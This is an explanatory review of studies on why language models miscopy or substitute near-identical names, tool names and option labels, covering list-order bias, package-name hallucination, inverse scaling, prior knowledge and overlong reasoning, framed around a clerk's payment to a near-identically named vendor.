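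The names rarely made a difference. The researchers estimated how strongly each model preferred the more common name on each task, and only 6 of 29 estimates were clearly different from zero. The order of the tools mattered far more. The models strongly preferred the first of three tools, and the preference was even stronger with two. When two tools for placing orders differed only in the name of the tool or its server, all five models chose the first in 92% to 100% of trials.

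Because the tools were equivalent, none of these choices was wrong. The requests never mentioned a tool's name, so the model had no name to copy. In this way they resemble the clerk's second request, for "the people who do our printer paper", more than the request for Northgate Supply Ltd. When a model has only the names to choose by, it seems to rely on list order rather than elaborate inference.

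One small name change did have a large effect. The researchers took two email tools and renamed one tool's `to` parameter `recipient_id`. All five models then chose the renamed tool in only 1% to 10% of trials. When the researchers used the name `receiver` instead, the models chose that tool in 35% to 51% of trials. The models apparently took `recipient_id` to mean that the tool required an identifier rather than an email address. Most of the preference disappeared when both tools included a written explanation of the field.

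That inference is sensible if nothing else distinguishes the tools, but it can override a firm requirement. In another test, the user asked to copy a second person into the email, which only one of the two tools could do. All five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it came second. When the researchers gave it the `recipient_id` parameter, three of the five models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials.

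Of the study's findings, this looks the most like the Northgate error. In both, a detail of a name suggests something plausible, and the model rejects the candidate that the request had singled out. The study can't show whether model size plays a role, because each model comes from a different company. It does show that models can make a spurious inference without long written reasoning, since these models did little or none.

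### Small models also fail to copy

Small models often fail to copy names from the list they are given, unlike the smaller model in the Northgate story, which is less capable but does copy from the list. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies models of up to 8 billion parameters that call tools which don't exist. The names are plausible, but they come from naming patterns learned in training rather than from the list in the prompt.

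Their remedy, PA-Tool, changes the list to suit the model. A developer gives the model a tool's description and asks it to suggest a name 32 times. Each suggestion *s* gets a score:

score(*s*) = number of other suggestions within edit distance τ of *s*

Edit distance is the number of single-character changes that turn one string into another, and τ is a fifth of the length of the longest suggestion. The suggestion with the highest score becomes the tool's new name, on the theory that a model repeatedly generates names that were common in its training. For example, Figlet, a tool that turns text into large letters made of characters, became `ascii_converter`.

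With the new names, Llama-3.1-8B made 80% fewer errors of this kind on MetaTool, a test with 199 tools. It also made 24% fewer errors in which it chose a listed tool with a similar function. The effect was much weaker in longer conversations about retail orders, where the number of invented names fell only from 115 to 98. These gains suggest that prior knowledge of familiar names was interfering with copying. The same interference might cause a larger model to make mistakes with "Northgate Supplies", although here it affects small models.

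Larger models do better on the part of MetaTool that asks for a choice between tools with overlapping functions. Lee and colleagues report these accuracies with the original names:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 79.6% |

The tools overlap in what they do, as with Sudoku and tic-tac-toe, so this is only indirect evidence about similar names. Larger models weren't always better at recognising when no listed tool was suitable. Qwen2.5-3B scored 83.6% on this, compared with 78.3% for the 7-billion version, but the larger of the two Llama models did better than the smaller, with 53.5% against 43.6%. Lee and colleagues expect invented tool names to become less of a problem as models grow.

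The problem may not disappear as models improve. *Better Models* describes one user's session in which Claude Opus 4.8 added made-up fields, such as `requireUnique`, to about 20% of its editing calls. Removing the model's earlier thinking from the session halved the rate, and a fresh request to edit a file produced no such errors. In the calls the author inspected, the model had correctly reproduced the text it was supposed to copy. So a strong model can copy long passages exactly and still add a name that isn't in the tool's definition, particularly after a long history. The author suspects a change in training is responsible.

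### A smaller model that invents fewer package names

Programmers install *packages*, or pieces of shared code, by name from public registries. When a language model writes code, it sometimes tells the user to install a package that doesn't exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models the same 39,969 programming questions and checked every package name in the answers against the registries for Python and JavaScript.

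Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer names than Claude Sonnet 4.6, the larger model in Anthropic's range. This is the reverse of what an earlier study, which Churilov replicated, had found within model families. The shares of package mentions that were invented were:

| Answers | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.63% | 4.09% |
| Python | 4.38% | 5.13% |
| JavaScript | 2.04% | 1.67% |
| Questions from the forum Stack Overflow, two sets | 2.03% and 3.46% | 2.00% and 2.56% |
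| Questions written by a language model, two sets | 3.79% and 4.19% | 4.56% and 5.13% |

The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012 after correction for multiple comparisons), but Haiku did worse in JavaScript and on questions that people had asked. Sonnet declined or returned no usable code for 18.8% of the questions, compared with 1.3% for Haiku, so the two rates come from somewhat different sets of answers. Sonnet 4.6 also belongs to a later generation, so the models differ in more than size.

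Earlier versions of the paper partly attributed Haiku's lower error rate to reasoning, because Haiku had supposedly used extended thinking and Sonnet hadn't. Churilov has withdrawn this explanation, because the experiment's code never switched thinking on for either model, and now offers no mechanism. The names invented by the two models overlap very little, which suggests that they make different mistakes rather than Sonnet making all of Haiku's and some more.

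Inventing a name is also a different task from choosing one. The questions didn't list any packages, so the models had to supply the names from prior knowledge. A model that recalls package names poorly might still copy "Northgate Supply Ltd" correctly from a request.

Some invented names are also nearly identical to real ones. All five models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of those are a single edit away from the name of a real package. These 54 account for 1,571 of the 2,699 times that the models mentioned any of the 104. Some of them are probably slips from the real name, but many made-up names will be close to a real one by accident, because the Python registry holds about 857,000 names and the JavaScript registry about 4.2 million. Of the 104 names, 81 are within two edits of a real one. Such mistakes can be dangerous, because anyone can register an unclaimed name and attach harmful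 code to it, and somebody did so with one of the invented names after Churilov's experiment.

### Options whose names contradict their definitions

A model can also rely on an option's name even when it has been given the facts. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, found this in *typed decision models*, which receive a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Each option has a short name and a definition. In one task, "no" means that a record needs no human attention, and "yes" means that a person should inspect it.

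The researchers swapped the two definitions and left everything else alone, so that "yes" now meant that no attention was needed. A model that goes by the definitions should switch to the other name and so keep the same decision. The test counts how often the decision changes instead. To allow for the effect of the swap itself, the researchers repeated it with the neutral names 0 and 1:

| Model | Decisions changed, yes/no | Decisions changed, 0/1 |
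|---|---|---|
| Laya | 76.9% | 6.5% |
| Jev | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| Open-Jev | 19.5% | 3.6% |

Laya's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of answer, fell from 87.2% to 28.4% after the swap. Random strings such as xg6a6 and e97ce worked almost as well as 0 and 1, so the problem comes from what "yes" and "no" usually mean. But neutral names sometimes caused problems too. Open-Jev changed 26.0% of its decisions when the names were A and B, more than with "yes" and "no".

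Sun and colleagues also tested questions with three to sixteen options. In one, Laya had to work out the output of a short program, which was 0. It chose correctly when the names matched the definitions. After the researchers moved each name to the neighbouring definition, Laya still chose the option named "0", although its definition now gave the result as −17. Across all 683 questions, moving the names reduced Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 15.5%. Replacing the names with plain letters instead reduced it to 27.8%, so Laya had been relying on the names even when they were correct.

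"Yes" and "no" are not near-identical names, and none of these questions tests whether a model confuses similar strings. But the clerk's second request could produce the same conflict. Suppose the vendor list described Northgate Supplies Ltd as a caterer and Northgate Supply Ltd as a stationer. A model that went by the names might still send the printer-paper payment to Northgate Supplies, because the word "supplies" sounds right. Size and overthinking would be poor explanations for such an error in Laya or Open-Jev, because both build on language models with only a few hundred million parameters and neither writes any reasoning before it decides.

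## Why would a larger model change a name it could simply copy?

Larger models may change names more often, mainly because their stronger prior knowledge can make a familiar string more probable than the one in the prompt. Small models can also rely on prior knowledge, as Laya and Open-Jev did with the usual meanings of option names.

Several experiments support this explanation for text that looks wrong, such as a misspelling or a false statement. They support it less strongly for the Northgate request, because both firms' names look right and a model has probably learned nothing about either firm. There is also evidence against the explanation. When the prompt makes clear that the answer must come from the text, models usually copy what the text contains, even if it contradicts what they learned in training.

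### Four causes of inverse scaling

The contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran, the Inverse Scaling Prize, attracted 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. From the winning tasks, the organisers identified four likely reasons why larger models do worse:

- **Strong prior.** The model prefers a sequence it memorised in training to the one the prompt calls for.
- **Unwanted imitation.** The model reproduces mistakes that are common in human writing, such as faulty logic.
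- **Distractor task.** The model does an easier task that resembles the real one. Asked what a beagle is *not* a type of, it answers "dog".
- **Spurious few-shot.** The worked examples in the prompt are correct but share a misleading pattern. In one task, every good bet in the examples also happened to win, and larger models then judged a bad bet to be good because it won.

The distractor in a "distractor task" is a whole task, not a piece of material in the prompt.

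At least three of these causes could apply to the clerk's request, although none of the prize tasks involved a vendor list. A strong prior might favour "Supplies" because "office supplies" is a common phrase. Working out what the clerk meant could be a distractor task that the model does instead of returning the name. Last month's payment could act as a misleading example.

The cause matters for predicting how future models will behave. McKenzie and colleagues thought a sufficiently capable model could overcome distractor tasks and misleading examples because it would be able to do the real task. They found the effect of strong priors harder to predict. A larger model might learn when to trust the prompt, or its training might influence the output even more.

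### Typos, quotations and a new value for π

Resisting Correction is the prize task closest to copying a name. The prompt contains an instruction to repeat each sentence and a few examples of sentences repeated correctly. The last sentence contains a mistake, such as "prios" for "priors", and the test compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two spellings at that point. The two options are nearly identical, and the correct one is the misspelling, which the model can copy from the prompt. Small models usually repeated the mistake, while larger ones corrected it more often. Training to follow instructions strengthened this trend in two model series, even though the task only required following an instruction.

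In Memo Trap, the prompt gives the start of a quote, "Absence makes the heart grow", and specifies "heavy" as the last word. The model has to write "heavy" instead of the familiar "fonder". Most model series got steadily worse at this as they grew, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

The Redefine task gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. If the prompt says to redefine π as 462, the first digit of π is 4, but a model that relies on prior knowledge will answer 3. The results were noisier on this task, but in every series the largest model did worse than the smallest.

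All three tasks compare the probabilities of two supplied answers. Chen's tool experiments used a similar method, but the larger model's disadvantage disappeared when the models wrote their calls freely. The scoring method is less of a concern for these tasks because most of the models were trained only to continue text, which is what the prompts require. McKenzie and colleagues also show that when GPT-4 was told to repeat a sentence containing a misspelling, it corrected the misspelling in its written answer.

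A bigger difference from the Northgate case is that each task has one strange option. Prior knowledge should favour "priors" over "prios", since "prios" is not a word. "Supply" and "Supplies" are both ordinary in a company name, so prior knowledge should favour one over the other only slightly, unless something else in the prompt strengthens the preference.

Other words in the prompt can lead a larger model to change a name. *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a study by James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen of sentences such as "few squirrels gather nuts". Larger models were worse at predicting a sensible last word after "few". Michaelov thinks this was because they had learned the link between squirrels and nuts better, not because they understood "few" less well. If the clerk mentioned office supplies an hour ago, a similar association could make "Supplies"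 more probable after "Northgate", and a larger model might have learned that association better, though nobody has tested this with company names.

### Function names that swap meanings

Programming allows a stricter version of Redefine because a program follows its definitions exactly. In Python, `len` measures length and `print` displays text. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two names, so code after it must use `print` to measure length.

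Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, took 1,000 Python functions from public code and put a line like this above each one. They compared the probabilities that models assigned to two versions of each function, a correct one that followed the swap and an incorrect one that used the names in their usual sense. Every model gave the incorrect version the higher probability every time, so accuracy was zero at all sizes. In the OPT and GPT-3 families, the incorrect version's advantage in probability grew with model size. The trend was flat in CodeGen, a family trained on code.

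This is inverse scaling in confidence rather than in the number of errors, since even the smaller models got no answers right. Chat models, which had to pick the correct program from two, showed no common trend. The two Claude models of the time were right in 10% to 18% of cases, and the larger one did better. The OpenAI models were right in less than 4%, and their accuracy stayed flat or fell with size.

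Newer small models still make this error. When Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025) repeated the two-program test in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, GPT-4o mini was right 1.65% of the time and GPT-4.1 nano 2.80%. Guessing would give 50%, so both models almost always chose the familiar program. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4.1 nano improved to 14.35%, while GPT-4o mini barely changed. Both are small for their model families, so the retest doesn't show how size affects the error today.

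### Do still larger models recover?

Soon after the contest, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran all 11 prize tasks on four sizes of Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters. The largest had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. Performance on one improved steadily with size, and six were *U-shaped*, meaning that performance fell as models grew and then rose again.

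Wei and colleagues speculate that distractor tasks could explain the U-shaped curve. A small model can do neither the real task nor the distractor task, so it guesses. A medium-sized model can do only the distractor task, so it is consistently wrong. A large model can ignore the distractor task and do the real one. This explanation doesn't fit Resisting Correction very well, because the small models there were mostly right rather than guessing.

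A U-shaped curve also doesn't mean that the largest model is the best choice. Resisting Correction and Memo Trap count as U-shaped, but McKenzie and colleagues note that on both tasks the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. Redefine remained one of the four tasks with inverse scaling. Ameya Prabhu, one of the contest's organisers, told Communications of the ACM that only some tasks had become U-shaped.

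A single worked example in the prompt helped more reliably. It made scaling U-shaped or flat on all four remaining tasks, and the 540-billion-parameter model improved on each. Longer reasoning also seems to help more recent models. Gema and colleagues found that it improved performance on Resisting Correction in all three models they tried. Reasoning may therefore help when a strong prior causes the errors.

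### Names that someone has altered

The best evidence on names from more recent models comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*. They altered names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked eight models to summarise each one. If a student's essay calls Confucius a US philosopher, a faithful summary has to repeat the error. An output therefore counts as a harmful factuality error if it contains the original name and not the altered one, because it is unfaithful to the source even though it is true.

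They altered the names in two ways:

- Soft replacement converts the name to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, adds random noise and picks the vocabulary entry closest to the result. "Einstein" might become "Bohr".
- Hard replacement asks GPT-4o for a different name of the same kind and of similar length. "Albert Einstein" might become "Isaac Newton".

With soft replacement, GPT-4o restored the original name in 5.35% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 2.81%. The gap was slightly wider in the Llama family, with 4.78% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.88% for the 1-billion-parameter one. Each case seems to be one altered name rather than one summary, because the paper's significance tests imply about 25,000 cases per model, or 25 names per text.

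These rates look low mainly because summaries are short. In 83% of GPT-4o's cases, the summary contained neither the original name nor the altered one, so it had no chance to get the name wrong. The paper's full results make it possible to leave out such cases and recompute the rates:

| Model | Original restored, all cases (soft) | Original restored, if either name appears (soft) | The same (hard) |
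|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 1.88% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3B | 2.84% | 13.4% | 6.2% |
| Llama 8B | 4.78% | 20.1% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.81% | 19.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.35% | 32.1% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.88% | 33.0% | 11.8% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 3.88% | 24.6% | 10.1% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 7.65% | 41.2% | 13.7% |

After a soft replacement, GPT-4o restored the original name in about a third of the cases where it used either the original or the replacement. The size effect remains when the rates are recomputed this way, and in the Llama family it grows from a factor of 2.5 to 3.5.

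The effect is much smaller with hard replacement, where GPT-4o restored 9.7% of names and GPT-4o-mini 7.8%. The same contrast appears when the models rephrase a text, a task in which they leave out fewer names. GPT-4o restored 19.5% of names and GPT-4o-mini 4.0% after soft replacement, but only 4.1% and 2.7% after hard replacement. One possible reason is that soft replacement always produces a single vocabulary entry, even for a name of several words, so the result may look more like a mistake. Two plausible company names on a vendor list are more like hard replacements, which suggests that model size would have only a small effect there.

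Some restorations may not involve prior knowledge. Li and colleagues may have altered only the first appearance of a repeated name, in which case the model could have copied the original from further down. To check this for GPT-4o with hard replacement, they left out every name that appeared more than once. Near the start of texts, where most repeated names are, the restoration rate fell from 4.39% to 1.67%. Part of that drop comes from shorter mentions of minor names, but the rate also fell, from about 11% to 7%, when only summaries containing the original or altered name were counted.

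### A choice between the text and the facts

Li and colleagues also gave the models questions with two options, the original name and the altered one, together with the altered text. This is closer to the clerk's task, because the model has to choose a candidate and the text supports only one. The models chose the name in the text this often:

| Model | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 70.3% | 78.8% |
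| Llama 3B | 66.4% | 83.3% |
| Llama 8B | 54.4% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The larger models mostly followed the text less, although the 3-billion-parameter Llama did best with hard replacements. The options always came in the same order, with the original first, so a preference for the first option could have affected the results. The pattern changed when the models had to write the name themselves. After soft replacement, Llama 8B gave the altered name 54.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% for Llama 1B. GPT-4o also gave it slightly more often than GPT-4o-mini, at 58.1% against 55.7%. Offering the true name as an option seems to be part of why the larger models depart from the text, and a vendor list also shows the model the wrong name.

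The paper describes its reasoning models as more robust than the others. This is consistent with o1, which restored fewer names than GPT-4o in summaries after soft replacement, but not with o4-mini, which restored more than any other model. Neither model has a non-reasoning version to compare it with, so it's unclear from the results what reasoning contributed.

Telling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the given text and no "interior knowledge" roughly halved the restorations in their summaries after soft replacement. Such a large effect from a short instruction suggests that the restorations came partly from a misreading of the request. A person who asks for a summary might well want the errors fixed. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), a study of models that read text from images, telling two 4-billion-parameter models not to correct anything reduced the extra errors on altered text by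 roughly 30% to 50%, but one model's error rate on normal text rose from 0.29% to 0.66%.

### When the model can't look back

Prior knowledge should matter more when the source is harder to consult. *When Less is More* (2026) tests an extreme case in which one model compresses a text into a small set of numerical memory slots and a second model reconstructs the text from those slots alone. The researchers trained compressors with 0.6 to 90 billion parameters and, in their main tests, used the same 8-billion-parameter model for every reconstruction.

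Larger compressors more often replaced unusual facts with familiar ones. A white strawberry became a red one, and a blue-banded bee became a honey bee, each a near-identical name with a common word in place of an unusual one. To measure this, the researchers planted false facts in texts and asked about them after reconstruction. When each slot stood for four tokens, answers based on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen compressor matched the text 83% of the time, versus 74% for the 32-billion version. In the LLaMA family, the figure fell from 83% at 1 billion parameters to 71% at 90 billion.

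The large compressors still reproduced more of the wording overall. On a standard measure of word overlap, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.97 and the 0.6-billion one 0.95. The larger model in the toy calculation likewise copied better but made more errors overall. The most faithful models were often those with 3 or 4 billion parameters rather than the smallest, particularly under heavier compression.

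A clerk's request stays in the prompt, so the model can refer back to its exact wording. The compression result would apply more directly to an assistant that summarises a long conversation and then pays an invoice using its own summary.

### Models that copy even what they know to be false

An experiment with much smaller models found almost the opposite of a strong prior. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, planted a false answer, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia, among unrelated true statements. Two worked examples told the models to answer only from the text. There were 111 facts, and the researchers also asked about each one without any text to see whether the model knew it. These are the results for the Pythia family with the longer texts, which had 31 lines:

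| Pythia model | Facts known without the text | Planted false answer copied | Planted true answer read, when the fact was unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 5 of 111 | 38.4% | 25 of 106 |
| 410 million | 41 | 94.6% | 68 of 70 |
| 1 billion | 27 | 97.3% | 83 of 84 |
| 1.4 billion | 83 | 96.4% | 28 of 28 |
| 2.8 billion | 95 | 95.5% | 16 of 16 |

Copying rises sharply between the two smallest models and then levels off. Most of the jump occurs because the smallest model often failed to find the planted line even when it was true, as the last column shows. Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters copied the false answer nearly every time. The largest model had learned 95 of the facts and still copied almost as often as models that had learned far fewer, so learning more facts made little difference to copying.

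Size had no such regular effect in Mamba, a family of models with the same training data but a different way of carrying information through a text. The copying rate was 50.8% at 370 million parameters, 70.9% at the next size up, 29.4% at 1.4 billion and 76.3% at 2.8 billion. The 1.4-billion model mostly gave its own answer instead of copying. At least at this scale, a model's design can evidently affect how faithfully it copies a source more than its size does.

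Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, also studied Pythia and a similar family, Cerebras-GPT, but without telling the models to rely on the text. They put a word in front of a question and measured

Δ = the word's score with the added text − its score without it

A positive Δ means that seeing the word made the model more likely to repeat it. The added text might be a false statement, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", or a single random word, such as "Calculator". As model size increased from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, Δ for false statements fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while Δ for random words rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The Pythia models showed the same two trends.

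So larger models gave less weight to a statement that conflicted with a stored fact, but more weight to a word with no bearing on the question. These results measure changes in scores, not the number of wrong answers, and they don't contradict the near-total copying that Sadi and colleagues found when the prompt asked for it. They are mildly reassuring for the clerk. A model has no stored fact that conflicts with paying Northgate Supply Ltd, so the name is more like the irrelevant word, which larger models repeat more readily. But the same tendency could also boost "Supplies" if that word is in the prompt.

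The Pythia models had not been trained to follow instructions, unlike the models in *Harmful Factuality*. That may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results, especially since such training made larger models in the Inverse Scaling Prize worse at copying mistakes as written. Sadi and colleagues leave open whether instruction training would make their models more or less faithful to the text.

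### How the wrong answer wins

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked at the probabilities behind a wrong answer. A model writes one token at a time, and in this experiment it always took the most probable one. An answer can often begin in several ways, so the researchers added up the probabilities of all its acceptable first tokens:

P_mass(c) = Σ P(v), summed over every token v that can begin answer c

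In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, which the model could begin in several ways. It gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, which with minor variants added up to about 0.50. But "Mos", the beginning of a wrong answer, had 0.312, more than any single beginning of the right one, so the model wrote "Mos".

Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a *commitment failure* if the right one had a P_mass of at least 0.2. They asked each model 3,000 short factual questions:

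| Instruction-tuned model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 2,751 | 453 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1,908 | 777 | 41% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 2,559 | 401 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 1,659 | 780 | 47% |

Larger models are more likely to give the right answer when it is available to them. As size increases, commitment failures fall from 65% to 42% of the total of commitment failures and correct answers in the Qwen models, and from 48% to 37% in the Llama models. The paper concludes that larger models "misfire more often on what they know". The number of such failures does rise, but larger models also have the right answer available much more often, so they have more opportunities to fail.

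Splitting probability among several beginnings is mainly a problem for small models and for *base models*, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Large instruction-tuned models usually put nearly all of the right answer's probability on one beginning, and they make errors when a different answer's first token is even more probable. When a model chose a wrong first token despite a P_mass of at least 0.2, the wrong token's average probability rose from 0.31 to 0.57 between the smallest and largest Qwen models, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama family. In base models, it stayed near 0.30 at all sizes, so larger models were more confident in these errors only after instruction tuning.

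About 80% of the commitment failures were of another kind, in which the model got the first token right and the rest wrong. For example, it wrote Adam Levine when the answer was Adam Smith. It is doubtful that the model "knew" the answer in such cases, because "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith's P_mass even if the model was going to write Adam Levine all along. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this problem with P_mass.

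### Where the two Northgates part ways

Near-identical names belong to this second kind. What follows is inference, because Yeom and colleagues asked models to recall answers and never gave them a name to copy.

Northgate Supply Ltd and Northgate Supplies Ltd begin with the same tokens, perhaps "North" and "gate", although the division depends on the model. The model can't pick the wrong firm while writing these shared tokens, and its confidence in them doesn't indicate which firm it will pay. It chooses between "Supply" and "Supplies" at the next token. If it writes "Supplies", it will probably then add "Ltd", because the rest of both names is the same. The error would fit with Chen's finding that models usually attend to the correct tool and still write another one's name.

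Greater confidence alone wouldn't make this error more common. Suppose that only these two tokens matter, that *s* is the lead of "Supplies" over "Supply" in the model's scores, and that *k* measures how sharply the model turns a lead into a probability:

P("Supplies") = 1 / (1 + e^(−ks))

If the lead *s* is 0.2 (an invented value), the probability of "Supplies" is 55% when *k* = 1 and 95% when *k* = 15. If *s* is −0.2, the probabilities are 45% and 5%. A model that always takes the most probable token writes "Supplies" when *s* = 0.2 and "Supply" when *s* = −0.2, whatever the value of *k*. If the model instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, a higher *k* makes it wrong more often when *s* = 0.2 and less often when *s* = −0.2.

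When models always pick the most probable token, a larger model can make more errors only if "Supplies" is the most probable token in more cases. A strong prior could cause this, as could the note about last month's payment or a paragraph of reasoning that ends by naming the wrong firm. Sharper probabilities would then make the error look as certain as a correct copy.

Names that differ by a word in brackets, such as Northgate Supply Ltd and Northgate Supply Ltd (Scotland), pose a slightly different problem. The first name is also the beginning of the second, so the model has to stop at the right point. Yeom and colleagues describe the same situation with George Washington and George Washington Carver. Among errors in which the first token was correct, the second token was also correct in 21% to 44% of cases for the smallest models and 77% to 83% for models with 70 billion parameters or more.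 With near-identical names, a larger model might likewise copy most of the name correctly before making an error.

A model can miscopy a single token without being misled by prior knowledge. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) describes a model that wrote "Ipv" when copying a random key that contained "IPv". "IPv" is the more familiar form because it appears in the names of internet protocols, so a strong prior would have favoured the right answer. The model copied the characters on either side correctly.

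## When does longer reasoning turn a right choice into a wrong one?

Prior knowledge can change a name before a model writes any reasoning. In the clerk's story, however, the larger model writes a whole paragraph of reasoning that seems to lead it to the wrong payee.

Longer reasoning sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. This is clearest when the prompt contains irrelevant material that looks usable, or when the problem is hard and the model keeps revising its answer. Picking a tool from a list is closer to picking a payee, and in that task the model's choice rarely changes during the reasoning. No experiment shows that long reasoning about names harms larger models more than smaller ones, and the main study linking model size to wordy errors has serious weaknesses.

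### Three meanings of overthinking

Overthinking can merely waste tokens or make the answer worse, and it can make the answer worse in two ways. All three things could happen after the clerk asks to pay Northgate Supply Ltd:

- The model settles on Northgate Supply Ltd at once, spends another thousand tokens checking the list and returns Northgate Supply Ltd. It has wasted tokens, but the payment is right.
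- The model settles on Northgate Supply Ltd, begins to doubt the clerk's typing and returns Northgate Supplies Ltd. It has abandoned a correct first answer.
- The model starts from the note about last month's payment and argues from there to Northgate Supplies Ltd. It has built an argument on an irrelevant cue, and may never have had the right answer.

A model can both abandon an answer and be misled by the note in a single trace, meaning the reasoning it writes before its final answer. Showing the first requires knowing what the model would have answered earlier, while showing the second requires deleting the note and checking whether the error goes away.

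The clerk's request supplies the answer, so the model should need little reasoning. But *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* cites studies in which models did not follow an instruction to answer directly, or discarded a correct answer they had been given and kept thinking.

### Counting an apple and an orange

The best evidence on irrelevant cues comes from Gema and colleagues, who tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI and developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In their simplest task, they told a model that it had an apple and an orange, added one to five distractors, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always 2. The distractors were either puzzle-like statements about numbers, such as probabilities, or snippets of Python code.

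The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked for a certain amount of thinking, with keywords from "don't think" to "ultrathink" and a token budget, or with the low, medium and high settings of OpenAI's models. In the natural setup, they let each model answer every question five times and ranked the five answers by length. Accuracy changed as follows from short to long reasoning:

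| Distractor and setup | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles, controlled | Nearly 100% to 85–90% | Roughly stable | No comparable fall |
| Number puzzles, natural | Similar fall | Slight fall | 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Python code, controlled | Nearly 100% to about 80% | Rose from a lower level | Little change |
| Python code, natural | Smaller fall | Rose with one distractor, unclear with more | Little change |

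The other Claude models also became more distracted as they reasoned longer, while OpenAI's models mostly did not. o3 may have been stable on the number puzzles partly because its reasoning there was shorter.

This is the closest published match to the third meaning of overthinking. The prompt states the answer plainly, and the puzzles are distractors, like the note about last month's payee. In the traces that Gema and colleagues examined, models often began with the distractors, considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors. They also tended to try to use all the information in the prompt, which is helpful in most tasks.

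OpenAI's models had a different weakness. When the researchers worded a trivial question like a famous paradox, the models recognised the paradox and applied its complicated solution. One prompt gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. In the controlled setup, o3 did better with more distractors in the prompt, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

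Two other tasks are less like choosing from a vendor list. The first was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours predicted grades best, but with longer reasoning Claude Opus 4 relied more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but are less predictive. Showing it 8 or 16 example students with their grades largely prevented this shift. The second task was to solve 200 logic puzzles. In the natural setup, Opus 4, o3 and R1 all became less accurate as their reasoning got longer. In the longest traces, the models tried one arrangement after another and second-guessed earlier deductions. Results in the controlled setup were mixed.

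The results from Gema and colleagues make the clerk's story plausible for a model of any size that reasons at length. However, none of their tasks has near-identical candidates, and they didn't set out to compare model sizes.

### Why long answers look worse than they are

Wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than right ones, as the survey also notes. Hard questions produce both longer reasoning and more errors, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

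Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 100 requests that give the exact name, using 200 tokens on each, and gets 97 right. It uses 2,000 tokens on each of 100 vague requests and gets 80 right. The long answers have almost seven times as many errors as the short ones, but the extra tokens may not have changed any answers, or may even have prevented some errors on the vague requests.

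Both of Gema and colleagues' setups deal with this problem by comparing answers to the same questions. In the natural setup, however, a run that has already gone wrong may become longer while the model tries to resolve the contradictions. The controlled setup reduces this risk by fixing the budget beforehand, but models followed the requested budget only loosely, and a word like "ultrathink" might itself suggest that the question is hard.

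*Stands to Reason* (Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues, 2025) provides a counterexample. It asked models whether an expression was literal or idiomatic in its sentence, and found no consistent link between reasoning length and correctness. Even the strongest correlation, −0.305 for a 70-billion-parameter model on one dataset, was weak.

Even that weak link may not mean that longer reasoning causes errors. Annotators reviewed samples of the larger models' answers that had been marked wrong, and judged between a third and 60% of them to be valid because the official label was wrong or the sentence was ambiguous. An ambiguous sentence could easily both lengthen the reasoning and lead to an answer that is marked wrong.

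Phelps and colleagues also compared reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reasoning models' average scores were higher by 0.024 at 14 billion parameters, 0.017 at 32 billion and 0.035 at 70 billion, but lower by 0.167 at 7 billion. Reasoning was therefore associated with better results in the larger models, the opposite of the clerk's story. The drop at 7 billion is probably largely due to an extra round of mathematical training, which had made that model much worse at idioms before it was trained to reason.

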